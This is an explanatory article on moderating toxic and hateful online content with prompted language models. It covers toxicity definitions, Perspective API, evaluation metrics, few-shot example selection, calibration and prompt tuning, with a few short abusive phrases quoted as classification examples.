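# Moderating toxic content with prompted language models, and the limits of the method

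## What counts as toxic content, and what does it mean to moderate it by prompting?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. Large platforms receive far more text than their staff could read, so they use software to find what is rude, abusive or hateful. For years that software was mostly a classifier, a program that learns from thousands or millions of comments labelled by hand. Prompting is a newer method in which someone describes the task to a general-purpose language model in ordinary words, adds the post, and takes the model's output as a verdict. Researchers call the wider family of such methods prompt learning. These methods get a language model to do a task through its input, without changing its parameters.

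### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse. The public page for its classifier, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Annotators, who label comments for training and testing, work from nearly the same definition. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave annotators that wording and asked them to label each news comment very toxic, toxic, not toxic or unsure. They also asked separately about insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks (hateful or negative comments targeting someone for who they are).

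The definition has two conditions, that a comment is rude and that it is likely to make people leave, and a comment can meet one without the other. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's public wording requires both, while its annotation scheme let raters apply the label on either ground alone. They also doubt the claim that toxic comments make people leave, citing an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, so at least some toxic content keeps readers on the platform. A toxicity label is probably best read as a record that raters found a comment rude, and only as a rough prediction of whether readers will leave.

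The definitions that *SMARTER* (2025) collects from earlier datasets describe offensive language as rude, derogatory, obscene or insulting language that someone uses to upset or embarrass people. Hate speech attacks a group, or a person as a member of one. "You're an idiot" is toxic and offensive, but it is not hate speech because it doesn't attack the person as a member of a group. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender among the relevant identities, and adds that international law has no universal definition of hate speech.

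*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) shows how far the two categories differ in practice. The researchers searched Twitter for words from a crowd-sourced list of hate terms, and at least three people labelled each of about 25,000 matching tweets. Although every tweet contained a listed term, only 5% were labelled hate speech by a majority of coders, while 76% were labelled offensive but not hateful. People were quoting rap lyrics, for instance, or using a reclaimed slur in everyday talk.

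Datasets define toxicity differently. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) defines toxic speech as vulgar or profane language, whether or not it abuses anyone. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) uses toxicity as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. A film review that swears in delight is toxic under the first definition but not the second. An accuracy figure for "toxicity detection" therefore means little unless readers know how the labels were defined. Even raters who share a definition disagree with each other.

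The distinction between explicit and implicit abuse applies to all of these categories. It goes back to *Understanding Abuse* (2017), a typology by Waseem and colleagues that classified abuse by whether it targets an individual or a group and by how explicit it is. Implicit abuse does not "immediately imply or denote abuse", a wording that *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) still builds on. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives two mild examples. "You are worthless and don't deserve to be here" is explicit, while "Someone of your background must find this task challenging" is implicit because the reader has to infer the insult.

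Implicit hate is hostility toward a group conveyed without slurs or open insults, for instance through irony, stereotype or coded words. "I can't stand immigrants" is explicit. "Funny how quiet this street was before *they* moved in" may be implicit hate or a complaint about one noisy family, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

### Four tasks

Moderation software can do several things with a toxic text. *You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of prompt learning for toxic content, tested three of them.

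Toxicity classification gives a whole text one label. In one example, the text mocks a stranger's reading comprehension in obscene terms, and the correct label is "toxic".

Toxic span detection marks the words that make a comment toxic. In a comment that begins "keep hiring imbeciles like this jerk", it should mark "imbeciles" at characters 13 to 21 and "jerk" at characters 33 to 36. A human moderator can check a highlighted word faster than a label on the whole comment.

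Detoxification rewrites the text to remove its toxicity while keeping its meaning. For example, "What a chicken crap excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason", which is still a complaint.

Rule enforcement means deciding whether a post breaks a particular platform's or community's rules, and which one. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) define the task as choosing a number from 0 to *m*, where *m* is the number of rules and 0 means the post breaks none. Suppose a baking forum's third rule bans self-promotion. A cheerful comment with a link to the writer's own cake shop gets the answer 3, even though it isn't toxic. One of the benchmarks they use, HateModerate, sorts sentences under 41 labels drawn from Facebook's hate-speech policy.

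### Classifiers that learn from labels

A supervised classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs match the labels on a set of comments as closely as possible. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier that turned each tweet into a list of features *x*, mostly counts of words and short phrases, and gave each feature a weight *w*. For each class, it computed a probability of the form 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where *b* is a constant. If a word appears mainly in hateful tweets, training raises its weight, which raises the score of every later tweet that contains it.

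Later classifiers mostly build on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a large amount of unlabelled text. Developers then add a small output layer and continue training on labelled comments. The resulting classifier uses word order and surrounding words much better than a word count does, but it still learns what "toxic" means from the labels.

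Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, is the best-known classifier of this kind. A developer sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind its first models, explained the score as how similar the comment is to comments that people had called toxic. The training target can come from raters' votes. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of a comment that 7 of 10 people call toxic, for which a system might predict a 70% likelihood that a reader would find it toxic.

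*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the network that Jigsaw later put into production. It reads raw bytes instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings and emoji are less likely to confuse it. It was pretrained half on web text and half on a corpus of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, then fine-tuned on 38 million human-labelled records. It beat a customised multilingual BERT on average across twelve languages, though not in English.

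At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, by Jigsaw's count, and it became a standard tool for researchers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, and they sharply criticise it as a research tool. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text and ignored the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a real post has a 70% chance of being toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

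The service is in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the final day, offers no direct help with migration, and attributes the closure to progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. The open-source classifier Detoxify is an obvious substitute, but its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

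### Why researchers turned to prompting

Labelling toxic content is expensive. Goyal et al. collected fifteen judgements on each of 25,500 comments, or 382,500 in total. He et al. blame this cost for the lack of a comprehensive dataset of the different types of toxic content.

Trained classifiers that do well on one dataset also often do worse on another, partly because the definitions differ and partly because, as *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues, each dataset encodes the norms and dialects of one community at one time. Hartmann and colleagues report a stark case from Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best cut-off, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.33. Some of that failure is due to researchers using a toxicity model to measure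 incivility, but this use is common.

New terms are the remaining problem. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) examines two sets of abusive posts that share pandemic vocabulary. In one set 85% of the abuse was explicit, and in the other only 8%. The second set included remarks such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", which readers can recognise as abuse only if they know something about the pandemic. A classifier whose training ended in 2019 had no examples of the word to learn from. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with sarcasm and with dog whistles, which are phrases whose hostile meaning only insiders recognise.

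Prompting may partly ease each of these problems. Moderators can write an instruction without labelled training data, although they still need labelled posts to test whether it works. Mazzoni and Failla note that a fixed classifier may need new annotations and more training when a platform changes its rules. With a language model, moderators can supply the new rules as text. They can also explain a new slur in the prompt on the day it appears, if someone has noticed it.

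### What it means to guide a frozen model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, written *p*(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of numbers. To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. Asking a yes-or-no question about a post makes the model a classifier, because its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token can be read as its answer.

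Fine-tuning changes some or all of θ by continuing the training on labelled examples. With a frozen model, θ stays the same and only the input text varies, so the same copy can classify a comment for one customer and translate a menu for the next. Developers commonly steer a frozen model in four ways.

An instruction states the task in plain words, for example "Is the following comment rude or disrespectful? Answer Yes or No." Giving the model an instruction without any labelled examples is called zero-shot prompting.

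In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a handful of comments with their correct labels before the new comment. These labelled comments, called demonstrations, show the model what its answers should look like.

A soft prompt is a short sequence of input vectors that don't correspond to real words. Prompt tuning trains these vectors on labelled data while keeping the model's parameters θ fixed.

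With a written policy, the platform puts its own rules in the prompt and asks the model to apply them. Those rules are then the standard, so whoever edits them changes what counts as toxic.

Guard models fall between the two approaches. Developers fine-tune them to classify content as safe or unsafe, usually using a fixed list of harms, but Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma also accept a policy in the prompt.

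### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 20 of 100 posts are toxic, and a system flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the system flags, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, which stays low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is less informative here because a system that flagged nothing would score 0.80, close to this system's 0.85.

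Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are toxic. The system above wrongly flags 10 of 80 harmless posts, or one in eight. If it screened 10,000 posts of which only 100 were toxic, with the same error rates, it would catch 75 toxic posts and flag about 1,240 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 0.60 to roughly 0.06. This matters when reading research results because many test sets contain a far larger share of toxic text than a real platform does. He and colleagues, for example, balanced their classification datasets to half toxic and half not.

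An average over several classes can also hide poor performance on one of them. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their classifier, but on hate speech alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on offensive tweets, which were much more numerous.

### From 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large frozen model could take on new tasks from an instruction and a few examples. In 2021 researchers introduced the main forms of prompt tuning, and *Latent Hatred*, by ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, provided a benchmark for implicit hate. Lees and colleagues described the new Perspective model in 2022. He and colleagues published their study in 2023, and at the end of that year Meta released Llama Guard, with its list of harms written into the prompt. ShieldGemma followed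 in 2024. According to Hartmann and colleagues, platforms cut their moderation staff and loosened their rules from 2024 on. In February 2026 Kath and colleagues surveyed language models at every stage of abuse detection, from labelling to appeals. In October Mazzoni and Failla tested models that take written rules and past decisions as input but return a choice or a probability instead of prose.

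## How do instructions and examples make a language model classify toxic text?

A programmer can turn a yes-or-no question into a working toxicity classifier in a few minutes, but its accuracy can depend on details a human reader would barely notice, such as a missing space or the order of the examples in the prompt.

### From a question to a score

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) used a short template to make a language model classify text. The template gives the text in quotation marks, then a question on the next line, such as "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?", and ends with the line "Answer:". Replacing "a threat" with another description changes what the model is asked to look for. For toxicity, they adapted Perspective API's definition.

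The program looks up how probable each label word is as the next token after "Answer:". Label words are the tokens that stand for the classes, here "Yes" and "No". Suppose P(Yes) is 0.30 and P(No) is 0.15. The other 0.55 belongs to continuations such as "It" or "The". The program rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.67

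With a threshold of 0.5, the comment counts as toxic. A platform can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more toxic comments.

The rescaling can hide the fact that both answers were unlikely. P(Yes) = 0.002 and P(No) = 0.001 also give 0.67, although the model would then almost certainly have written something else. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues at Google describe a version of this problem in *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023). Their prompt put each answer between markup tags, with a space on either side, and "Yes" and "No" together had a probability of almost 1. The "Yes" score correlated at 0.64 with the average verdict of human raters. When they removed the spaces, the model could also choose tokens that joined "Yes" or "No" to the bracket of the next tag, and the correlation fell to −0.09, which made the score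 useless.

Other researchers ignore the probabilities and read only the word the model writes. This works with services that don't return probabilities, but it leaves no score to set a threshold on.

### Correcting for a default answer

A prompt can favour one answer whatever the comment is. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a way to measure and remove this bias, which they call contextual calibration. The program first puts a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the comment would go. An unbiased prompt should then give each answer a score of 0.5. If it gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No", the program divides the real comment's scores by these numbers and rescales the results:

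- Yes: 0.67 / 0.6 = 1.11
- No: 0.33 / 0.4 = 0.83
- Corrected score: 1.11 / (1.11 + 0.83) = 0.57

With two classes, this has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.6. The comment in the example still counts as toxic, but a comment that originally scored 0.55 no longer does.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores for three content-free inputs, one of them an empty string. The correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points on tasks such as sorting film reviews and news topics. Such a simple fix can work when the model already ranks texts well but the cut-off is wrong. With one prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many film reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have made it right 94% of the time.

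None of those tasks involved toxicity. An empty comment is harmless, so a model is right to answer "No" when asked whether "N/A" is toxic, but the correction would treat that answer as a bias and push real comments towards "toxic". *Batch Calibration* (2023) documents a related failure in a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards a match, perhaps because the two are identical. A team with a few hundred labelled posts can probably do better by using them to choose its threshold.

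Contextual calibration doesn't make the score a reliable probability. A calibrated model can score "N/A" at exactly 0.5 and still be wrong about half of the comments it scores at 0.9.

### The first tests

Schick and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise toxicity in text that language models had written. They used sentences that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had generated and Perspective API had already scored. For each of six attributes, including toxicity, threats and profanity, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring sentences. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%.

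These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy. The test left out sentences with middling scores, which are harder to classify, and the "correct" labels came from Perspective instead of people. The researchers also used 2,000 labelled sentences per attribute to choose the threshold. The finding that accuracy rose steeply with model size is more robust.

Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, tested the model on real comments from YouTube and Reddit. They asked "Is the following text sexist? Answer yes or no", along with a matching question about racism. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was 55% with one example in the prompt and 67% with three, two hateful and one not. The best results came from a prompt that included one sexist, one racist and one neutral comment and had GPT-3 choose among those three labels.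 Its accuracy was then 85% for sexism and 83% for racism.

Part of that last jump comes from a change in the test. The three-way version had twice as many neutral comments as racist ones, so a program that never answered "racist" would have scored 67%. But the examples do seem to have helped, because F1 also rose, from 0.67 to 0.79 for racism and from 0.68 to 0.77 for sexism, and a program can't raise its F1 by never flagging anything.

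Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, turned the question round. They measured how likely the model would be to write the comment itself. One prompt asks for a text that contains toxic content, and another asks for a text that doesn't. After each prompt, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the comment's tokens:

*s*(prompt) = Σ log *p*(token *t* | prompt, earlier tokens)

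If the comment's total log-probability is −40 after the toxic prompt and −41 after the harmless one, the score is e^−40 / (e^−40 + e^−41) = 0.73, and the comment counts as toxic. This method is attractive because every word of the comment contributes some evidence, whereas a yes-or-no answer depends on a single token.

In practice, small models given only an instruction were barely better than guessing. With a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, the yes-or-no method had macro-F1 scores (the plain average of the F1 for each class) of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.53 on three datasets, and the generative method scored 0.54, 0.54 and 0.48. A simple list of bad words scored 0.55, 0.49 and 0.65, so it matched or beat both methods on two of the three datasets. The word list had an unfair advantage on the third dataset, because the dataset's creators had found the posts by searching for keywords.

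Instruction tuning made a large difference. Developers train a pretrained model further on many tasks written as instructions, so that it learns to follow them. *Respectful or Toxic?* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) compared older models with FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, on eight hate-speech datasets. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN-T5 had macro-F1 scores between 0.54 and 0.83. It beat Perspective on six of the eight datasets. On three, it also beat a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) that the researchers had fine-tuned on the same dataset.

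This result is only loosely "zero-shot", because FLAN-T5's training had included toxic-language detection. Most developers of later models don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how much labelled toxic text those models were trained on.

### Wording and label words

The older models in the same study were sensitive to the choice of label words. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave them each post followed by "This text is" and compared the probabilities of two adjectives. They tried all 25 pairings of five hostile words (harmful, abusive, offensive, hateful, toxic) with five benign ones (respectful, kind, polite, neutral, positive). The best pair on average, "respectful" and "toxic", had a macro-F1 of only 0.43. When they instead picked the best model and pair for each dataset, the scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.70. But picking the best pair requires labelled posts, and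 zero-shot prompting was supposed to work without them.

Label words matter partly because a model is more likely to answer with words that appeared often in its training text. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a topic test with the same number of items in each of 14 classes, and it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". *From Specialization to Generalization* replaced category names with the letters A, B, C and so on. This worked substantially better, although the model was being fine-tuned and not just prompted.

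How the prompt describes toxic text also affects the results. One of Wang and Chang's datasets consisted largely of racial abuse, much of it against Black people. A prompt asking for "hatespeech" scored a macro-F1 of 0.43 on it, and one that mentioned ethnic slurs and insults to Black people scored 0.54. More detail wasn't always better. On another dataset, a yes-or-no question about "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" scored 0.55, while a question that listed six adjectives, from "rude" to "disrespectful", scored 0.35. Wang and Chang studied the datasets before writing these prompts, so the prompts drew on knowledge that a moderator wouldn't have about future posts.

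Schick and colleagues found that some changes to the prompt, such as swapping individual words in the question, hardly mattered, but removing "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse. When the prompt asked only about "toxic language", without defining it, the smaller models performed at chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

Some of these problems have faded as models have improved, but a prompt that works in one setting can still fail in another. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) evaluated prompts in eight languages other than English and found that each language often needed its own prompt.

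### What the examples add

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) represents few-shot prompting as *y* = *M*(*t*, *D_k*, *x*). The model *M* takes a task description *t*, a set of *k* demonstrations *D_k* and the new post *x*, and outputs a verdict *y*.

Examples can convey most of a classification task to a language model, even without written instructions. Mittal and colleagues prompted a 540-billion-parameter Google model with a toxicity policy and several examples. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments passed, was 0.805. When they deleted the policy and left just the example comments with their answers, balanced accuracy fell only to 0.780.

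Demonstrations are less reliable at limiting a model to the permitted answers. Chiu and colleagues first gave GPT-3 their three labelled comments without an instruction. It produced 143 different answers instead of three, including "transphobic", "vegan" and "lolwut". When they added a sentence naming the three labels, GPT-3 almost stopped giving other answers, and the share of exactly correct labels rose from 65% to 71%. But the share of sexist comments it detected fell from 79% to 50%. Some of this drop may be due to comments that were hateful in more than one way. Without the instruction, GPT-3 could answer "sexist, racist", which the researchers counted as a correct detection of sexism.

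Examples can also show a model what the posts look like. Wang and Chang added a few randomly chosen, unlabeled posts from the same dataset to their generative prompts. On one dataset, the F1 for offensive posts rose from 0.36 to 0.62, but the F1 for harmless posts fell from 0.71 to 0.57. The added posts presumably made the text the model predicted more like real social media text, since without labels they couldn't have taught it how to separate offensive posts from harmless ones.

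Labelled examples can make a model stricter without making it much better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. When Mittal and colleagues kept the policy and removed the examples, balanced accuracy barely changed, falling from 0.805 to 0.801. With the examples, the model caught more of the toxic comments (77.4% compared with 73.1%) but passed fewer of the harmless ones (83.5% compared with 87.0%).

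Adding a toxic example to a prompt can also make a model more lenient, whereas adding toxic examples in ordinary training usually makes a classifier predict "toxic" more often. Mittal and colleagues added one extreme comment to their prompt, a direct insult with a homophobic slur, labelled as a violation. The model then flagged 1,166 of 5,000 comments, down from 1,441. They explain that the model treats the examples in the prompt as typical cases, so if the violations shown are all severe, mild ones no longer resemble them.

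The test added only one comment, and the only reported result is the number of flags, so the explanation is plausible but far from established. If it's right, a moderator who wants to catch mild insults should include some in the prompt, along with some borderline but harmless comments.

### Order and balance

Zhao and colleagues found that the mix and order of examples in a prompt can bias a model's answers. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones. If most of the four were positive, the model tended to answer "positive", which they call majority label bias. It also tended to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias), and the last example could outweigh all the others. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative.

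Reordering the same four example reviews in the prompt could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Using 16 examples didn't remove this instability.

These results are compatible with the experiment with the extreme comment. An extra toxic example adds another "toxic" label to the prompt, which should make the model flag more comments, but it can also make the typical violation look more severe, which should have the opposite effect. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the example and the model. The experiments also used different models. One used a small GPT-3 without instruction tuning, and the other used an instruction-tuned model 200 times its size.

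Some recent models are much less sensitive to how examples are presented. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested prompts for finding criminal defamation in German tweets, varying the order of the examples and the ratio of defamatory to lawful ones. These changes barely affected Google's Gemma-4 26B but had a large effect on EuroLLM 22B, a European model of similar size. The combination of order and ratio that scored best during development did worse than the default on a fresh test set, so some of the apparent gains from this kind of adjustment were noise.

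Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, also found that the effect of example order varied by model. Putting the most relevant example last, next to the new post, helped two GPT models but not Mistral or Llama 2. Requiring equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the prompt generally lowered accuracy. A team that wants to know the best order for its own model will probably have to test different orders, preferably on posts that it didn't use to write the prompt.

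### Choosing examples for each post

A prompt can use different examples for each new post. In retrieval, a program searches a pool of labelled posts for ones that resemble the new post and puts those in the prompt. It can look for shared words, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Or it can turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and pick the posts whose embeddings are closest to the new post's.

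Bonagiri and colleagues used retrieval to classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from their titles. They defined harm more broadly than toxicity, including clickbait and misinformation. For each new title, they retrieved a set of example titles that together covered as many of its aspects as possible, rather than simply the nearest ones. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 69% of the time without examples and 78.6% with twelve retrieved ones.

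That's a large gain, but the main comparison is between retrieved examples and no examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing examples carefully and how much from having any. Crowdworkers, experts and language models also chose each correct label by majority vote, which may favour language models in the evaluation.

*Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Kim and Lee, 2025) did include random examples. Kim and Lee tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the implicit-hate dataset from *Latent Hatred*, and retrieved examples from the dataset's training set. Besides plain word matching, they tried putting examples about the same target group first. For instance, if a post was about Jews, the program looked for other labelled posts about Jews. The table gives their results with eight examples. The last column is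 recall minus precision for hate, which they use as a measure of over-sensitivity.

| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Recall minus precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.695 | 0.176 |
| Random | 0.705 | 0.160 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 0.738 | 0.100 |
| Same target group first | 0.734 | 0.089 |
| Adaptive choice | 0.768 | 0.094 |

Randomly chosen examples raised macro-F1 by only 0.01. Choosing examples by word matching raised it by another 0.03 and considerably reduced the excess of false alarms. One likely reason is that the model tends to flag any post that mentions a vulnerable group, and a similar post labeled "not hate" counteracts this.

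The adaptive method starts with examples about the same target group. It switches to word matching if those examples are not similar enough to the post and the model's explanation relies on a quoted phrase of one to three words. Kim and Lee tuned the similarity cut-off on separate labelled data. Using only one of the two conditions gave a macro-F1 of about 0.74, no better than plain word matching, so the extra gain depends on a rather fragile rule. The method still missed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which the model took for a personal opinion even though a retrieved example about refugees was labelled "hate".

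Retrieval did poorly on a harder test, the German defamation study. Gnadt and colleagues used 3,263 tweets, about 13% of them defamatory under the criminal code. They tested four open models with eight examples each, chosen by word matching, embeddings, a mixture of the two, methods that favour variety, or random choice. The other methods barely beat random choice. A fixed set of eight examples, the best of many random sets they tried, did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.754 on Gemma-4 26B compared with 0.733 for the best retrieval method. They tried the fixed set on only that model, and picking the best of many sets involves some luck, so the lead may be smaller than it looks.

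The law partly explains why retrieval helped in one study and not in the other. Two tweets can insult the same politician in similar words, but only one may be a crime, because the courts weigh honour against freedom of expression. Similar examples show the model the topic but not necessarily the legal threshold.

The way the examples were chosen may also explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. A tweet's neighbours clearly carry information about its label, since a very simple program that copied the label of the single most similar tweet had a macro-F1 of 0.644, better than most runs of the three weaker models. In their main experiments, though, Gnadt and colleagues always retrieved equal numbers of defamatory and lawful tweets, so the model couldn't tell from the prompt whether most of the similar tweets were defamatory. Kim and Lee describe no such balancing.

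### How many examples, and when they help

Adding more examples to the prompt doesn't always improve classification. Bonagiri and colleagues found practically no difference between 8 and 14 examples (78.2% and 78.1% accuracy for GPT-4o mini). Gnadt and colleagues found that going from 4 to 8 examples raised the average macro-F1 by 0.029. With more than 8, Gemma-4 26B got slightly worse, while the other three models kept improving.

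*PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hossan and Roy Dipta, 2025) describes a system that sorts Bengali posts into six categories, such as political hate, religious hate and sexism. Its prompt contained 120 examples, 20 for each category, and the system took a majority vote over at least three prompts with different examples. Surprisingly, when the researchers tried 3, 7, 10, 16 and 20 examples per category, 3 worked best. They suspect that the model, Qwen3-32B, makes poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt, a weakness that other researchers had found in earlier models.

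They didn't test that explanation, and the comparison covered only 174 posts, so four posts make a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Their official entry still used 20 examples per category. It labelled 67.6% of 10,000 test posts correctly, compared with 73.6% for the winning system and 57.6% for a program that always gave the most common answer. The comparison is at least good evidence that a team shouldn't fill the prompt with examples just because there's room.

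Examples seem to help most when the model couldn't guess the standard from the instruction, as with defamation under German law. Across the four models that Gnadt and colleagues tested on it, average macro-F1 was 0.495 without examples and 0.574 with eight. The weakest model gained the most, rising from 0.240 to 0.411, while the strongest rose from 0.658 to 0.702.

Clear instructions help even a very capable model apply legal standards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.44 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the relevant legal sections. It reached 0.716 when the researchers split the legal test into six questions and added retrieved examples, though they didn't measure how much each change contributed.

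The gain is much smaller when the category is familiar and the prompt already describes it well, as with Google's toxicity policy. Longer descriptions also seem to help little in such cases. When Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of each type of harm, accuracy rose by at most 0.37 percentage points.

Examples sometimes lower accuracy. A single example can lead the model to repeat that example's label, and Zhao and colleagues say this is why accuracy often drops between zero examples and one. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that even correct examples can leave some models less accurate than they were without any. The safest practice is to measure zero-shot accuracy first and keep the examples only if they improve on it.

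A team with plenty of labelled posts can fine-tune a model instead of prompting one. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 36 datasets averaged 0.70 over 17 tasks, compared with 0.55 for a prompted GPT-5 mini. The prompted model scored higher on three of the tasks, including one about hate against women and immigrants (0.67 to 0.57).

A much smaller set of labels can be enough for fine-tuning. Retrieval already requires a labelled pool, and Gnadt and colleagues had only a few thousand tweets in theirs. When they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on such tweets, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.741, slightly better than the much larger Gemma-4 26B with the best retrieval prompt.

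When the fine-tuned model flagged a tweet as defamatory, it was right 70% of the time, but it found only 43% of the defamatory tweets. The prompted model found 74% of them, but more than half of its flags were wrong. The prompted model is therefore better for picking out tweets for a person to check, while the fine-tuned model wrongly flags fewer tweets.

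## How does prompt tuning work, and how well does it classify toxic text?

A moderator who writes prompts by hand has to guess which wording, label words and examples will suit the model. Prompt tuning replaces this guesswork with training. Without changing the model, a program adjusts the numbers that make up the prompt until the model's answers match the labels on a set of posts as closely as possible.

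### The numbers that training changes

A neural network can only process numbers, so a language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. In T5-large, one of the middle sizes of Google's T5, each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a comment of 30 tokens becomes a grid with 30 rows and 1,024 columns. A written prompt adds more rows, all of which must come from the table.

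Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped the requirement that each token in a prompt match a real word. They placed extra rows of numbers, together called the soft prompt, in front of the text and learned the numbers through training. Each row takes the place of one token, so it is a kind of virtual token.

Training looks for the soft prompt *P* that makes the correct labels as probable as possible:

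maximise over *P*: Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *P*, *xᵢ*; θ)

Here *xᵢ* is a labelled comment, *yᵢ* is the word for its correct label, and θ stands for the frozen parameters. Suppose a comment is toxic, but the model gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.2. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, or 1.61. The program uses backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, to calculate how a tiny change in each number of the soft prompt would affect the loss. It shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other comments. If the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. Full fine-tuning works the same way, except that the program shifts the model's own parameters.

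A soft prompt of 100 virtual tokens for T5-large contains 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 trained numbers. *Scaled Prompt-Tuning for Few-Shot Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives the model's size as about 770 million parameters, so the soft prompt is about 0.013% as large. A company could keep one copy of the model and a small file for each forum it moderates, instead of the separate copy of the whole model that each forum would need with full fine-tuning.

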